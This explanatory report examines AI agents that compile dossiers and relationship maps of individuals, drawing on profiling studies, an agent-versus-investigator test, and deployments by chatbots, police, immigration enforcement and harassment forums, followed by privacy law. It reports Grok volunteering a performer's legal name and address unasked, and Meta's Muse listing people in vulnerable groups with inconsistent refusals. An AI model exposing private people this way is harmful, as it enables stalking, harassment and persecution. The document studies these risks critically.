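Their program builds a personal knowledge graph, which is different from a social graph. Its points are mostly ideas and circumstances from one person's posts, such as "part-time work" or "university deadlines", and its lines connect related ones. Each point links to the post it came from, so when the program infers that somebody has a low income, it can cite their posts about rent and budgeting as evidence.

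GraphProfiler was right 86.7% of the time on invented users with eight labelled traits. The method of Staab and colleagues scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%, so the citations reduced accuracy slightly. A second test used 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex next to their usernames, and excluded comments that stated either directly. GraphProfiler scored 84.6%, against 92.1% for the method of Staab and colleagues. AutoProfiler scored 57.0%, mainly because it failed to finish on nearly a third of the users, most of whom had long histories.

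For the Reddit users, the program typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. To test whether those posts mattered, Khan and colleagues took 30 users the program had been right about, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, but most of the inferences were still right without them, because people reveal the same facts repeatedly. Someone who wants to hide their age or income would have to delete the cited posts and rerun the program several times.

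The program scores traits, not ties. The closest it comes to a tie is relationship status.

### Profiles that the subjects checked themselves

Casoria and Romano built a system that reads someone's LinkedIn and Facebook pages, including up to ten recent posts, and writes a profile. They recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network and asked each one to grade their own profile, since people are the best judges of many facts about themselves.

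The system extracted stated facts with a precision of 97.9% and a recall of 96.6%. Participants marked 711 items as correct, 15 as wrong and 25 as missing. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that drops sharply if either is low, was 97.3%. Building a profile took about eight and a half minutes and cost about $0.16.

Participants could report an item as missing only if they remembered that it was online, so forgotten items would make the recall figure too high. Casoria and Romano cite the same dependence on memory but call the figure a lower bound.

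The system also inferred things that the pages did not state, such as interests, tone and likely career path. Participants rated their agreement with these inferences at 4.73 out of 5 on average. Agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy, because few professionals would dispute that they have a clear career direction or a friendly tone, and people can agree with a description that fits many others equally well.

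In another test, where flattery would help less, the system predicted how each participant would rank four options, such as opening topics for a conversation. It predicted the first choice correctly about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So the profiles contained information specific to each person, though the participants were a small convenience sample of 14 acquaintances of the researchers, all with active public accounts.

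One of the 38 capabilities in Casoria and Romano's framework is mapping a target's relationships, but their system did not do this. The "social links" it scored were links to the person's other accounts, not to other people.

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring ties. Their agent starts with only a name and an affiliation, such as a university, and searches for everything else. After each round of searching, it reviews the facts it has collected, identifies gaps and chooses what to search for next. It can use new evidence to add facts, replace outdated ones or delete incorrect ones.

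The researchers divide what it finds into three tiers, which Nora's traces can illustrate:

- **Direct information** is stated outright, such as her running club in the race results.
- **Inferred information** follows from a single source. The payment note "boiler, my half" suggests that she shares a home.
- **Aggregated information** appears only when the agent combines sources, as when the obituary and the payment together suggest that Tomas is her partner.

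Most hidden ties would belong in the aggregated tier.

The first test covered 30 randomly chosen first authors from a computer science conference, all of whom had agreed to take part. Two annotators checked every fact. Three doctoral students in computer science did the same task as a human comparison.

| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
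| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's summary reports over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but these figures don't all come from the same run. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes, while GPT-4o finished within 10 minutes. Profiles were inexpensive with either model.

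The gap between 96 facts and 15 exaggerates the agent's lead. The researchers counted facts in the smallest pieces they could check, so a long publication list can yield many facts that a person writing a profile by hand would be unlikely to copy out. The students were also not trained investigators. They made no errors, whereas the profile by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained about seven wrong facts on average, and a reader would not know which ones were wrong.

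Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are unusually easy to research, so they ran a second test on 30 volunteers with more varied jobs and ages, who checked the facts about themselves. With GPT-4.1, the agent found 68 valid facts per person in about six minutes, and 92.3% of its facts were accurate. This is better evidence than the first test because the volunteers knew whether the facts were true, whereas annotators could confirm only that a web page supported them. But about half of the study's main participants were scholars, so even this group was probably more visible online than most people.

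The test on conference authors scored relationships as a separate category. On average, 93.5% of the facts in it were accurate, ranging from 83.6% with GPT-4.1 to 98.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is the only score for ties to other people among the studies here, and it measures only precision, because the annotators checked the ties the agent reported and had no list of the ones it missed. The category also combines family, friends and professional contacts. A co-author named on the same paper counts as much as a sister nobody has mentioned online, although researchers' co-authors are much easier to find.

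## December 2026: an agent compared with private investigators

On 1 December 2026, Paleka and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether an agent can find a person's ties. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the February study that identified Hacker News users by name. In the new study, the agent started with a named person and looked for that person's family, relationships and whereabouts.

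*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian security website SecurityLab, describes how the agent works. The operator supplies a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. The agent then searches, compares what it finds, tests its own hypotheses and writes a dossier, with almost no human help. It can use social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, but not the closed systems of governments or companies.

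Some of those commercial services search data from past leaks. Paleka and colleagues accurately describe their sources as ones "that anyone can query online", but a leaked record is not public in the way Edith Marsh's obituary is. Her family wanted the town to read it, while the people in a stolen customer file never agreed to its release. So the defence that an agent only reads what is already public applies to only part of its material. Bellingcat's use of leaked Russian records raised the same problem, though Bellingcat was investigating an attempted murder.

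*AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the researchers withheld the agent's details because of the risk of misuse.

### Eighty-eight questions about seven people

Chen and colleagues had compared their agent with doctoral students with no training in investigation. Paleka and colleagues hired three experienced private investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, and let them use their normal tools, paid databases and AI services. The investigators and the agent had to answer the same 88 questions about seven volunteers. The questions covered family ties, romantic relationships, home addresses and other personal details.

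| Who investigated | Correct answers | Average cost per investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, in about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, on a small budget | About 55% | $16 |
| Agent, on a larger budget | 78% | $70 |

These figures come from Antipov and fit the paper's claim that the agent was 18 times cheaper, since 284 divided by 16 is 17.75. Four hours at $72 an hour is $288, so the investigators' cost was almost entirely their time.

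On the larger budget, the agent cost a quarter as much as an investigator and answered far more of the questions. But the investigators stopped after about four hours, or roughly 19 minutes per question, so the test does not show how many they would have answered in a week.

The agent answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could. At least one investigator might have answered each of the other 73, so together they could have answered up to 83% of the questions. A client who hired all three and pooled their answers might have learned as much as the agent found, at about 12 times the price.

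The 88 questions cover only seven people, so the sample is still small. An investigator who confuses a volunteer with a namesake will probably get most of that person's roughly 13 questions wrong. If the agent had made this mistake with one volunteer and lost every point for that person, its score would have dropped from 78% to about 67%. That is still well above 55%, so its lead does not depend on one lucky case.

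The 18-fold saving is less certain. It depends on how much the agent had spent when its score reached 55%, and a slightly different set of questions could change that amount a lot. With seven different volunteers, the ratio might have been 10 or 30.

The investigators were also at a disadvantage because, as Antipov notes, they could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that exist only offline. This matters a good deal for ties, because a neighbour could quickly confirm whether Nora lives with Tomas Reyl. In the Skripal case, villagers who recognised a photograph helped to confirm who the suspect Mishkin was. The result therefore applies only to the online part of an investigator's job, though that may be the only part that matters to a stalker or fraudster who doesn't want to alert anyone.

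A percentage of correct answers also doesn't distinguish blanks from mistakes. At 78%, the agent got about 69 questions right. Its score would be the same whether it said it did not know the other 19 answers or wrongly named strangers for all of them.

### Dossiers that the volunteers read

In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, who had given informed consent after an ethics review. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100. Chen and colleagues' agent had produced its profiles for under $3, so this agent's investigations were much longer.

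Of the volunteers, 89 read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated their dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The median respondent was surprised by 11 findings, and 27% rated the potential harm from the information as high. The questionnaire also asked whether AI assistants should refuse such work.

According to Antipov, about 80% of the volunteers considered at least one of the facts uncovered extremely difficult to find. 爱范儿 instead reports that 80% were shocked by at least one finding. Only Antipov's version is evidence of the agent's skill, because someone can be shocked to see an old address that took two minutes to look up.

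Volunteers are well placed to rate accuracy because they know who their own parents and partners are. But a single rating covers 12,800 words, so a dossier that gets a volunteer's whole career right and names the wrong partner might still earn an 8. The rating also doesn't measure what the agent missed, because volunteers rate only what the dossier contains.

About a third of the volunteers did not complete the questionnaire. They may have found their dossiers too long, too dull or too upsetting, and each explanation would bias the results differently. The figure for harm is reasonably robust to this problem. It represents about 24 people, who would still make up 17% of the 140 volunteers even if none of the non-respondents agreed with them.

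It is harder to say how the volunteers compare with everybody else. People with a violent former partner or a second family may be less willing to let researchers investigate them, which would reduce the number of serious secrets in the sample. But some of the volunteers evidently write software, because the agent used traces that programmers leave. Programmers tend to leave more traces than most people, so their dossiers are probably longer than other people's would be.

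The volunteers also estimated how long a human would need to produce something comparable. The median estimate was 30 hours, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At $72 an hour, 30 hours would cost $2,160, about 22 times the cost of the dossier. But the volunteers were guessing, and they saw only the finished text, not the dead ends. The 18-fold saving from the comparison with the investigators is the better figure, even though it is based on only seven people, because it uses hours actually worked.

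### From separate facts to a hidden tie

In one dossier, the agent dated a volunteer's relationship with an ex-partner to 2017–2019 and wrote that the relationship with the current partner "may run back to 2017". The overlap suggested an affair, though neither date was compromising by itself. The volunteer confirmed the affair and commented that the finding "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden".

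The same reasoning could easily go wrong. Suppose the earliest picture of Nora and Tomas together shows them at a race in 2017, and Nora lived with somebody else until 2019. An agent that dated their relationship from the picture would report an affair. But two clubmates who became a couple in 2020 would have left the same picture. The agent's "may" was appropriate, but someone who reads a dossier looking for damaging information is likely to overlook it.

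The agent also found information about volunteers' parents. The dossier of the volunteer who had not expected to see her father named listed her as one of a colonel's children. A tie like this can come from a family history or an article about the parent's career. Another dossier described how a volunteer's father had vanished from the family home. The volunteer called this "something most of my friends don't know about me" and could not tell how the agent had found it. Antipov mentions another dossier with information about a relative in a psychiatric institution.

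An address can also help establish a tie, because people who share an address usually belong to the same household. The agent worked out one volunteer's address from his email domain, which abbreviated the street and house number. The volunteer believed that his address was not recorded anywhere online.

Besides reading web pages, the agent guessed addresses for parts of websites it had no link to and inferred people's time zones from the timestamps on their code changes. In Hartzog and Stutzman's terms, much of this material had neither search visibility nor clarity.

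Paleka and colleagues chose these examples because they were surprising, and write that the agent makes such finds "occasionally". The examples prove that an agent can recover a hidden tie, but they don't show how often it does so, because that would require a count of the hidden ties it missed.

A volunteer can consent to an investigation of their own life, but the resulting dossier also exposes people who have not consented, such as an ex-partner, a father or a relative in hospital. If an agent investigated someone for a stranger, that person would not have consented either.

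### Why nearly every dossier had a mistake in it

Almost 97% of the respondents, or about 86 of the 89, found at least one error in their dossier. The accuracy rating was still 8.2 because errors made up a small share of the claims. In a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% could not be settled.

A low error rate produces at least one error almost every time if a document is long enough. As an illustration, suppose each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false. The chance that a dossier with n claims contains at least one false one is then:

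P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.97^n

For 10 claims this is 26%, for 50 claims 78%, and for 115 claims 97%. A 12,800-word dossier contains 115 claims if it makes one every 111 words, and most biographical writing makes claims more often than that. The 97% therefore reflects the dossiers' length more than their quality.

Real errors are not independent, because a single mistake about identity can produce a whole paragraph of false claims. In one case, a family had set up a Facebook page for its cat, and the agent took it to be the profile of a volunteer's sister. The mistake is understandable, since a cat's page can show the family's surname, friends and living room, just as a real sister's page could. Once the agent has accepted that the sister exists, every further claim it makes about her is also false.

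Other errors could do real damage. One dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed were judged capable of serious harm, and that a false statement is easier to believe among thousands of words of true ones. The agent cross-checks its sources, and it detected that the researchers had planted false clues about one volunteer, but readers have no simple way to identify the 3% of statements that are false.

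Errors matter more in a social graph than in a list of facts, because people use a graph as a whole. Suppose a graph of Nora's contacts has 30 ties, each 95% reliable, and that errors are independent. The 95% is the share of checked claims that were neither false nor undecidable. The chance that all 30 ties are correct is 0.95^30, or about 21%, and on average one or two of the 30 people would have no such tie to Nora. Inferred ties may well be less than 95% reliable, since a dossier also contains easy claims, such as a job listed on a CV.

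The error rate grows if the agent continues outwards. Suppose it next looks up 30 contacts for each of the 30 people. The one or two wrong people (1.5 on average) would bring in about 45 contacts who have no connection with Nora through them. New mistakes would make about 43 of the other 855 wrong. This step would roughly double the error rate, from 5% to nearly 10%. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program for matching networks returned to its early matches for this reason, and an agent that builds a graph would need to do something similar.

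### The price of a thousand people, or a million

The case for calling this *mass* profiling depends on cost. The table shows total costs, assuming that the cost per person stays the same at any scale.

| What the buyer gets | Per person | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 55% of the questions | $16 | $16,000 | $16 million |
| Agent, 78% of the questions | $70 | $70,000 | $70 million |
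| Agent, full dossier | $100 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Investigator, 55% of the questions | $284 | $284,000 | $284 million |
| Human dossier, at the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours | $2,160 | $2.16 million | $2.16 billion |

The assumption may not hold, because websites block heavy users and a service that sells records may notice a customer who looks up a whole town. However, the researchers expect models to improve and running costs to fall.

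The number of investigators needed also used to prevent this, apart from the cost. At 30 hours per dossier, compiling a million by hand would take 30 million hours, or a year's work for about 15,000 investigators. An organisation that size is hard to recruit and harder to keep secret, and some of its members might object to the job or talk to a reporter. An agent removes that obstacle and most of the cost.

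Paleka and colleagues conclude that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". The table supports this for any state that can spend $100 million, though many states already keep registers of births and marriages and don't need an agent to find out who somebody's parents are. An agent would add what no register contains, such as friendships, affairs and the names behind anonymous accounts. It would make a bigger difference to private companies and political groups, which have no such registers.

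A jealous former partner needs only one row and one column. Once somebody has built an agent like this one and made it available, the price that person pays for a full dossier drops from about $2,160 to $100.

The number of errors grows with the number of dossiers. If each dossier contains 115 claims, as in the earlier illustration, and 3% of them are false and 13% of the false ones are seriously harmful, then a dossier contains 0.45 seriously harmful falsehoods on average, and a million dossiers contain about 450,000. Most of the people affected would never see the dossier and so could not correct it, whereas the volunteers could read theirs.

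A legal essay from more than a decade earlier offers a way to judge how much an 18-fold saving matters. Bankston and Soltani wrote *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* in response to *United States v. Jones*, a case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Five US Supreme Court justices wrote that this violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no clear rule for other kinds of surveillance. The essay proposed one based on cost, which Soltani (2014) summarises in *The Cost of Surveillance*: a new technique violates that expectation if it makes the surveillance ten times cheaper than it would be without the technique.

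By that rule, the agent that matched the investigators for $16 is over the threshold. The $70 run was only four times cheaper than an investigator, but it answered many more questions, and nobody measured what an investigator would charge to reach 78%. This is a difficulty for the rule, which works best when the old and new techniques deliver the same thing, such as the location of a car. The rule was also written for the police. An employer or an ex-husband who buys a dossier is not conducting a government search, so the rule can measure how far the old protection has eroded, but it does not make the purchase unlawful.

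### A dozen questions and a hundred and fifty ties

The comparison with the investigators scored answers about particular ties, not a whole contact network. There were about 13 questions per volunteer, and some concerned addresses and other personal details. If Nora has 150 ties, 13 questions would cover less than a tenth of them, even if each question were about a different tie.

The questions also favoured family and romance. That choice makes sense because people most want to keep those ties private, but they probably leave more traces than most. Relatives often have the same surname or address and appear in the same obituaries, and couples share holidays and bills. Ilse shared an office with Nora for two winters, but the only traces of their connection were a party photograph and a line of thanks in a thesis. An agent could answer 78% of questions about families and still miss most of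 a person's friends.

The ties among Nora's contacts are even harder to score. Her 150 contacts form 11,175 possible pairs, and she could not say for certain which of them know each other, so even a patient volunteer could not supply a complete answer key.

An invented population is one way around this, because its designers can decide who knows whom before the test begins. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tests language models on investigation and surveillance tasks in a simulation of Allentown, a city in Pennsylvania. All 16 models in one set of results got full marks for account resolution. Five got full marks for re-identifying a person, and seven scored −1.00. Such a simulation could in principle supply every true and false tie. But its residents leave only the traces its designers thought of, and the finds that most surprised Paleka and colleagues' volunteers came from traces the volunteers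 had not thought of.

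## 2025–2026: who uses these tools, and on whom

Evidence about use outside research is patchier than the test results. A contract proves that an agency paid for a tool, and a product page shows what the seller promises, but neither proves that the tool ever identified anyone's private connections. Journalists' tests show what a product can do, but not how often customers use it that way.

### Strangers with a chatbot

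In December 2025 the technology site Futurism published a test in which it asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. As Sherman (2026) recounts in *Dear Chatbots*, Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them, with very little resistance. Ten out of 33 is 30%, but the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 49%. Sherman blames both data brokers, which collect and sell personal records, and the chatbots that pass those records on.

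Two months later, Grok publicly disclosed the legal name of an adult performer. According to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, she had used a stage name since 2012, and she said that her legal name became public only through Grok and that other AI scrapers then spread it. CyberScoop reports that Grok also gave her address. Her date of birth is better supported, because it appears instead of the address in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* and in the headline of the original 404 Media report, as listed in the notes to a podcast episode (404 Media's *Ring Is Just Getting Started*).

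404 Media and the AI Incident Database both report that nobody had asked Grok for these details. Agents in the InferLink tests had also identified people when the user wanted only an ordinary analysis. The person Grok identified was real, and the database records her saying that impersonation accounts and reposts of stolen content followed. Grok had linked a name to a pseudonym without mapping her relationships, but a harasser can use a legal surname to find parents and siblings who never had a stage name to protect them.

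### Tools built for harassment

Doxxing means publishing someone's identifying details without consent, usually so that others can harass them. In August 2026 Antipov described how Open Measures, a group that studies online extremism, investigated an anonymous imageboard whose users coordinate threats and harassment. The group found discussions of at least three AI doxxing tools that had appeared since October 2025.

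The developers connected existing language models to search services and other people's databases of leaked records, rather than training their own models. The maker of the first tool asked forum members to report bugs, and they tried it on real targets while he added the features they suggested. In March 2026 another developer announced an agent that he said was fully autonomous and could prepare a complete dossier from a single request.

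That last claim is advertising, even if the seller is anonymous. The evidence of actual use is narrower. Open Measures found finished reports on at least four private individuals. The true number could be higher, because it also found mentions of the tools on a second forum and in a Discord channel, and its count would not include reports that users kept to themselves.

Forum members warned that the models invented details and mixed up different people. Such errors would bother a journalist more than a harasser, but they can still harm the person accused. The Maryland cyclist whom a crowd wrongly accused in 2020 needed police patrols around his home, and an agent can produce false accusations faster than a crowd can.

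### Meta's agent and the return of an old search tool

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and shop for its user, on 8 September 2026. Within weeks, journalists at the news outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking it for lists of people in particular groups. Antipov reports that the groups included undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, election workers, Iranian dissidents and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request.

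Muse drew on posts, comments, profile descriptions, and current and former usernames across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and sometimes added a full name or an employer from the open web. In one case it named a person whose identity news organisations had withheld for fear of persecution. In others it linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and matched a closed Instagram profile to a real person. It refused some requests, but inconsistently.

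Hunterbrook's results show what Muse could do in late September 2026, but not that anyone had used it to hunt for immigrants. The number of accounts per request also doesn't show how many of the people listed belonged to the group, which is more important. A woman who asked about abortion pills for a friend could easily appear on such a list, and she could be in as much danger as someone correctly listed.

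Muse restores much of the search capability Facebook removed in 2019, when it limited Graph Search. Muse can also read ordinary prose, so it can identify a trait in people who never declared it by liking a page. Other companies' assistants cannot easily do the same, because Meta has no general public API for searching posts.

Meta built privacy protections into Muse. Each user's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, and a second agent monitors its internet access and must request permission before sensitive actions. These measures mainly protect Muse's users from leaks and unwanted purchases, but the people on Hunterbrook's lists had never dealt with Muse.

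Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raises a related worry that the agent's memory may take in information about its users' friends, family and contacts. In the 2010s, users' address books similarly gave social networks information about people who had never joined. The risk follows from the agent's design, and Krištopaitytė presents it as a possibility.

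### Companies that sell investigations

Clearview AI sells police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photograph, and the software looks for matches among images the company has collected from the public internet. In September 2026, WIRED reported that Clearview was testing an extension called InquiryIQ. The extension takes a possible match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, according to *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) also lists associates among the things InquiryIQ could research.

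Clearview says that InquiryIQ is a prototype it has not released to police, and that a human would have to verify whatever it found. The company calls it an "analyst assistant" for repetitive work and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion. That is a real advantage over an officer searching manually, provided that somebody outside the police can see the record.

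Critics reply that the time an investigation takes has limited surveillance, and that an agent could combine details about different people into one convincing profile. The second objection is especially serious when the search starts from a face. Clearview's database holds more than 50 billion images, according to a contract description quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. If the software wrongly matched only one image in a billion, a single search would still return about 50 pictures of strangers.

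If the officer picked one of these strangers, InquiryIQ would then collect that person's real employer and friends. Those facts could all be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the mistake. Human review would catch it only if the reviewer rechecked the face match.

Use of Clearview's older face search is well documented. The investigations branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, signed a $9.2 million contract for it in September 2025. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using it months before an official notice requested six accounts for missing-person cases. Neither purchase shows that anyone outside Clearview has used InquiryIQ.

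Other companies already sell these tools. In *AI investigation tool*, Thomson Reuters advertises an agent that takes a question in plain language, searches paid databases and the open web, and uncovers "unknown connections". The advertisement promises links to the source data, which would let an investigator check each connection, but it gives no measure of how many are real.

Flock, whose cameras record passing vehicles, is working with co-presence evidence. *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (Bonk, 2026) describes a product still on trial in August 2026. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* summarises the prompts that WIRED examined. Fourteen of them needed only a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, without a number plate, name or description, and the tool could then attach names and addresses to the results. A more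 conventional search starts from one plate and lists the vehicles seen near it.

A camera on one street gives far more precise locations than those in the Flickr study, but it would also record the same two neighbours leaving for work every morning even if they didn't know each other's names.

### Immigration enforcement

ICE also made the clearest purchase of an agent advertised for mapping ties. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* cites procurement records showing that the agency had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to AI Solutions 87. The purchase was for the branch that identifies, arrests and deports people. On its website, the company promises rapid progress in "finding persons of interest and mapping their entire network", including family.

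Biometric Update describes the contract as covering network mapping and automated "skip tracing", the trade term for finding people who have moved or gone into hiding. Network mapping could help an agency find someone who has moved, since the person may be staying with a relative. The payments are on record, but the speed and reach of the mapping are the seller's claims, and Biometric Update relies partly on the company's marketing for what the software can do.

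Errors can affect people ICE was never looking for. Suppose a language model agent listed ten relatives for each of 1,000 targets and got 95% of the ties right, the rate used earlier for Nora's contacts. About 500 of the 10,000 people listed would not be related to a target, but officers might still visit their homes.

Language model agents are a small part of a much larger programme. 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants* reports that ICE budgeted up to that amount for contractors to verify people's addresses, including by watching them in person. The Intercept (2025) reports that one contractor, a subsidiary of the private prison company GEO Group, could earn $121 million from this work by 2027. At $100 each, the price in the December study, $180 million would pay for 1.8 million dossiers, but a language model agent cannot watch a house in person,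 as ICE planned to pay contractors to do.

### Intelligence services

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service has bought two British programs for about 5.4 million francs, as the newspaper Blick first reported. According to Netzwoche's *NDB investiert 5,4 Millionen Franken in KI-Analyse-Software* (2026), about 4.9 million went on Orbis, which analyses company networks and helps to identify the people behind them. Videris cost up to 432,400 francs and searches the internet for information on people and organisations, using AI methods that the service called unique on the market. The service awarded both contracts without a public tender.

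It defends Videris by saying that the program gathers only public information and stores nothing, because the service processes the results in its own systems. Viktor Györffy, a lawyer who heads a Swiss civil rights association, responds that obtaining personal data already counts as processing under Swiss law, and that Videris enables mass collection without a sufficient legal basis. Where the results are stored does little to answer his objection and matters less than how widely the service searches, because a dossier exposes the same ties on a Swiss server as on a British one.

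In February 2024, the independent oversight authority complained that the service lacked clear criteria and uniform rules for research in public sources. It found no sign of unlawful conduct in the searches it reviewed. That finding came before the purchase became public, so it applies to the service's earlier searches and provides little evidence about Videris.

For most other services, outsiders have to infer use from leaks, tenders and speeches. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 with a focus on Britain, draws on such material and is appropriately cautious. It concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI on vast quantities of public and private data and that AI can "likely" map relationships. It also finds that when the British government does regulate AI, it continues to exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules. This finding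 is better supported because laws are public.

Companies that supply AI models sometimes see part of this work. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to find social media posts calling for demonstrations about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators believed that the tool itself ran on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download.

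### People who watch the officials

Volunteers have used the same method on government employees. Engadget's *Meta blocks links to ICE List, a Wiki that names agents* describes a public site they compile, which records incidents involving immigration officers and names thousands of agency employees. Its organisers want to preserve information that would otherwise stay "fragmented, difficult to access, or undocumented", which is a fair description of practical obscurity. The case for compiling this information depends on the person's public role, which covers an officer's conduct during an arrest but seldom the officer's marriage.

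Muse could let one user do that work instead of a crowd, since ICE agents were among the groups Hunterbrook asked it to list. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Is Paying an AI Firm to Hide the Identities of Agents*, reports on a leaked memo in which an official told staff that new AI technology would protect them from exposure. Some feared that ICE could also use it to find whistleblowers. The agency pays to map immigrants' families, and few of the people it looks for could afford the protection it is buying for its employees.

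### Who could lose access

These users differ in how much they depend on a company that could refuse them.

| User | Main tool | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looking up a neighbour or former partner | A general chatbot such as Grok or Muse | The chatbot's maker |
| Harassment forum | Its own tool, built on borrowed models and leaked data | A model provider, if the model runs on its servers, and whoever supplies the leaks |
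| Police | Specialised products such as Clearview's face search | The seller, lawmakers and courts |
| ICE | Contractors' agents and human investigators | Lawmakers and courts |
| Intelligence services | Bought software and their own systems | Lawmakers and oversight bodies |

Refusals by a chatbot therefore matter most for the first group, though some are easier to get around than others. If Grok refuses to give someone an address, they can try another assistant with web search, but someone refused by Muse has no comparable way to search Facebook posts. By contrast, a ban could take away the coding assistant used by the builders of the protest monitor, but it could not stop them from running a model they had already downloaded.

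The data these tools use is harder to replace than their models. The forum tools would find little without the leaked databases, and Videris depends on what people and institutions have left publicly accessible. New limits on data access would affect Clearview less because it already holds its own copies of the images.

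## 1989–2026: limiting the data through law, platforms and self-protection

An agent can only connect traces it can reach. Courts, websites and the people in the records have all tried to make some traces inaccessible or keep them separate, with uneven results. A court ruling that binds a company does little to stop users of an anonymous forum, and access restrictions that stop those users may also stop reporters.

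### Three rulings on collected facts

The idea of practical obscurity entered American law through a case that journalists lost. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal record of a businessman whose family's company had been linked to organised crime by a state commission. The FBI kept such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. The rap sheets listed arrests, charges and convictions, many of which were already public at a courthouse or police station.

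In 1989 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI did not have to release a private citizen's rap sheet to reporters. The Court saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent person could find by searching courthouses around the country and a computerised summary in one place. It also held that the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act is to show what the government is doing, which a private citizen's rap sheet does little to reveal. The reporters' reasons for asking made no difference. The ruling limits what federal agencies must release, but anyone may still search court records, and a language model agent can now search many of them online.

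In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied similar reasoning to a company. A Spanish man complained that a search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper notice about the forced sale of his property over unpaid debts. The Spanish regulator let the newspaper keep the notice, which it had published lawfully. The court held that Google could still be required to remove the link from searches for his name, because a results page gives a "structured overview" of a person that readers could otherwise assemble only with great difficulty. Paleka and colleagues cite the ruling as recognizing that aggregation can interfere with privacy even when every source is public.

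An agent's dossier fits the court's description better than a page of links. But the remedy covers only searches for the person's name, so a search for the street or the auction could still find the notice. People in public life may not qualify for it. In 2019 the court also held that EU law did not require Google to remove links from its versions outside the EU. Reporters can still read the article but lose the easiest way to find it, which hinders them more than it hinders an agent that tries dozens of different searches.

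In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited police access to location records held by phone companies. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations, almost 12,900 points, without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining even seven days of such records was a search, which generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a person's movements reveal "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations", which are roughly what a social graph records.

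Paleka and colleagues connect American rulings of this kind with the mosaic theory, under which long-term collection can be a search even if anyone could have observed each item. *Carpenter* alone doesn't establish this, because no passer-by could have read the phone company's records. The ruling also restricts only the government, so a former husband or a reporter who buys a dossier needs no warrant.

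### Public facts under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no general exemption for public information. Nora's race time is personal data even though anyone can read it. A company that copies it needs a legal basis, often a "legitimate interest" that her interests do not outweigh. The company must normally tell her within a month that it got her data from somebody else, and she can object or ask for deletion.

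Stricter rules apply to sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. One exception covers facts that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, but it doesn't cover what the obituary of Nora's grandmother reveals about Nora, because her aunt wrote it. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU court held that publishing the name of someone's partner can disclose sensitive data, because the name can reveal that person's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, a single tie in a social graph may be sensitive even if no page mentions orientation.

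A firm that obeyed these rules could hardly profile a million Europeans in secret, because it would have to notify each of them. It might claim an exception for notices that take disproportionate effort, but an agent that can work out a person's home address could presumably find their email address too.

Data protection law is harder to enforce against firms abroad. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million over its face-search database. The company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The GDPR also does not cover national security activities, so it does little to restrict intelligence services.

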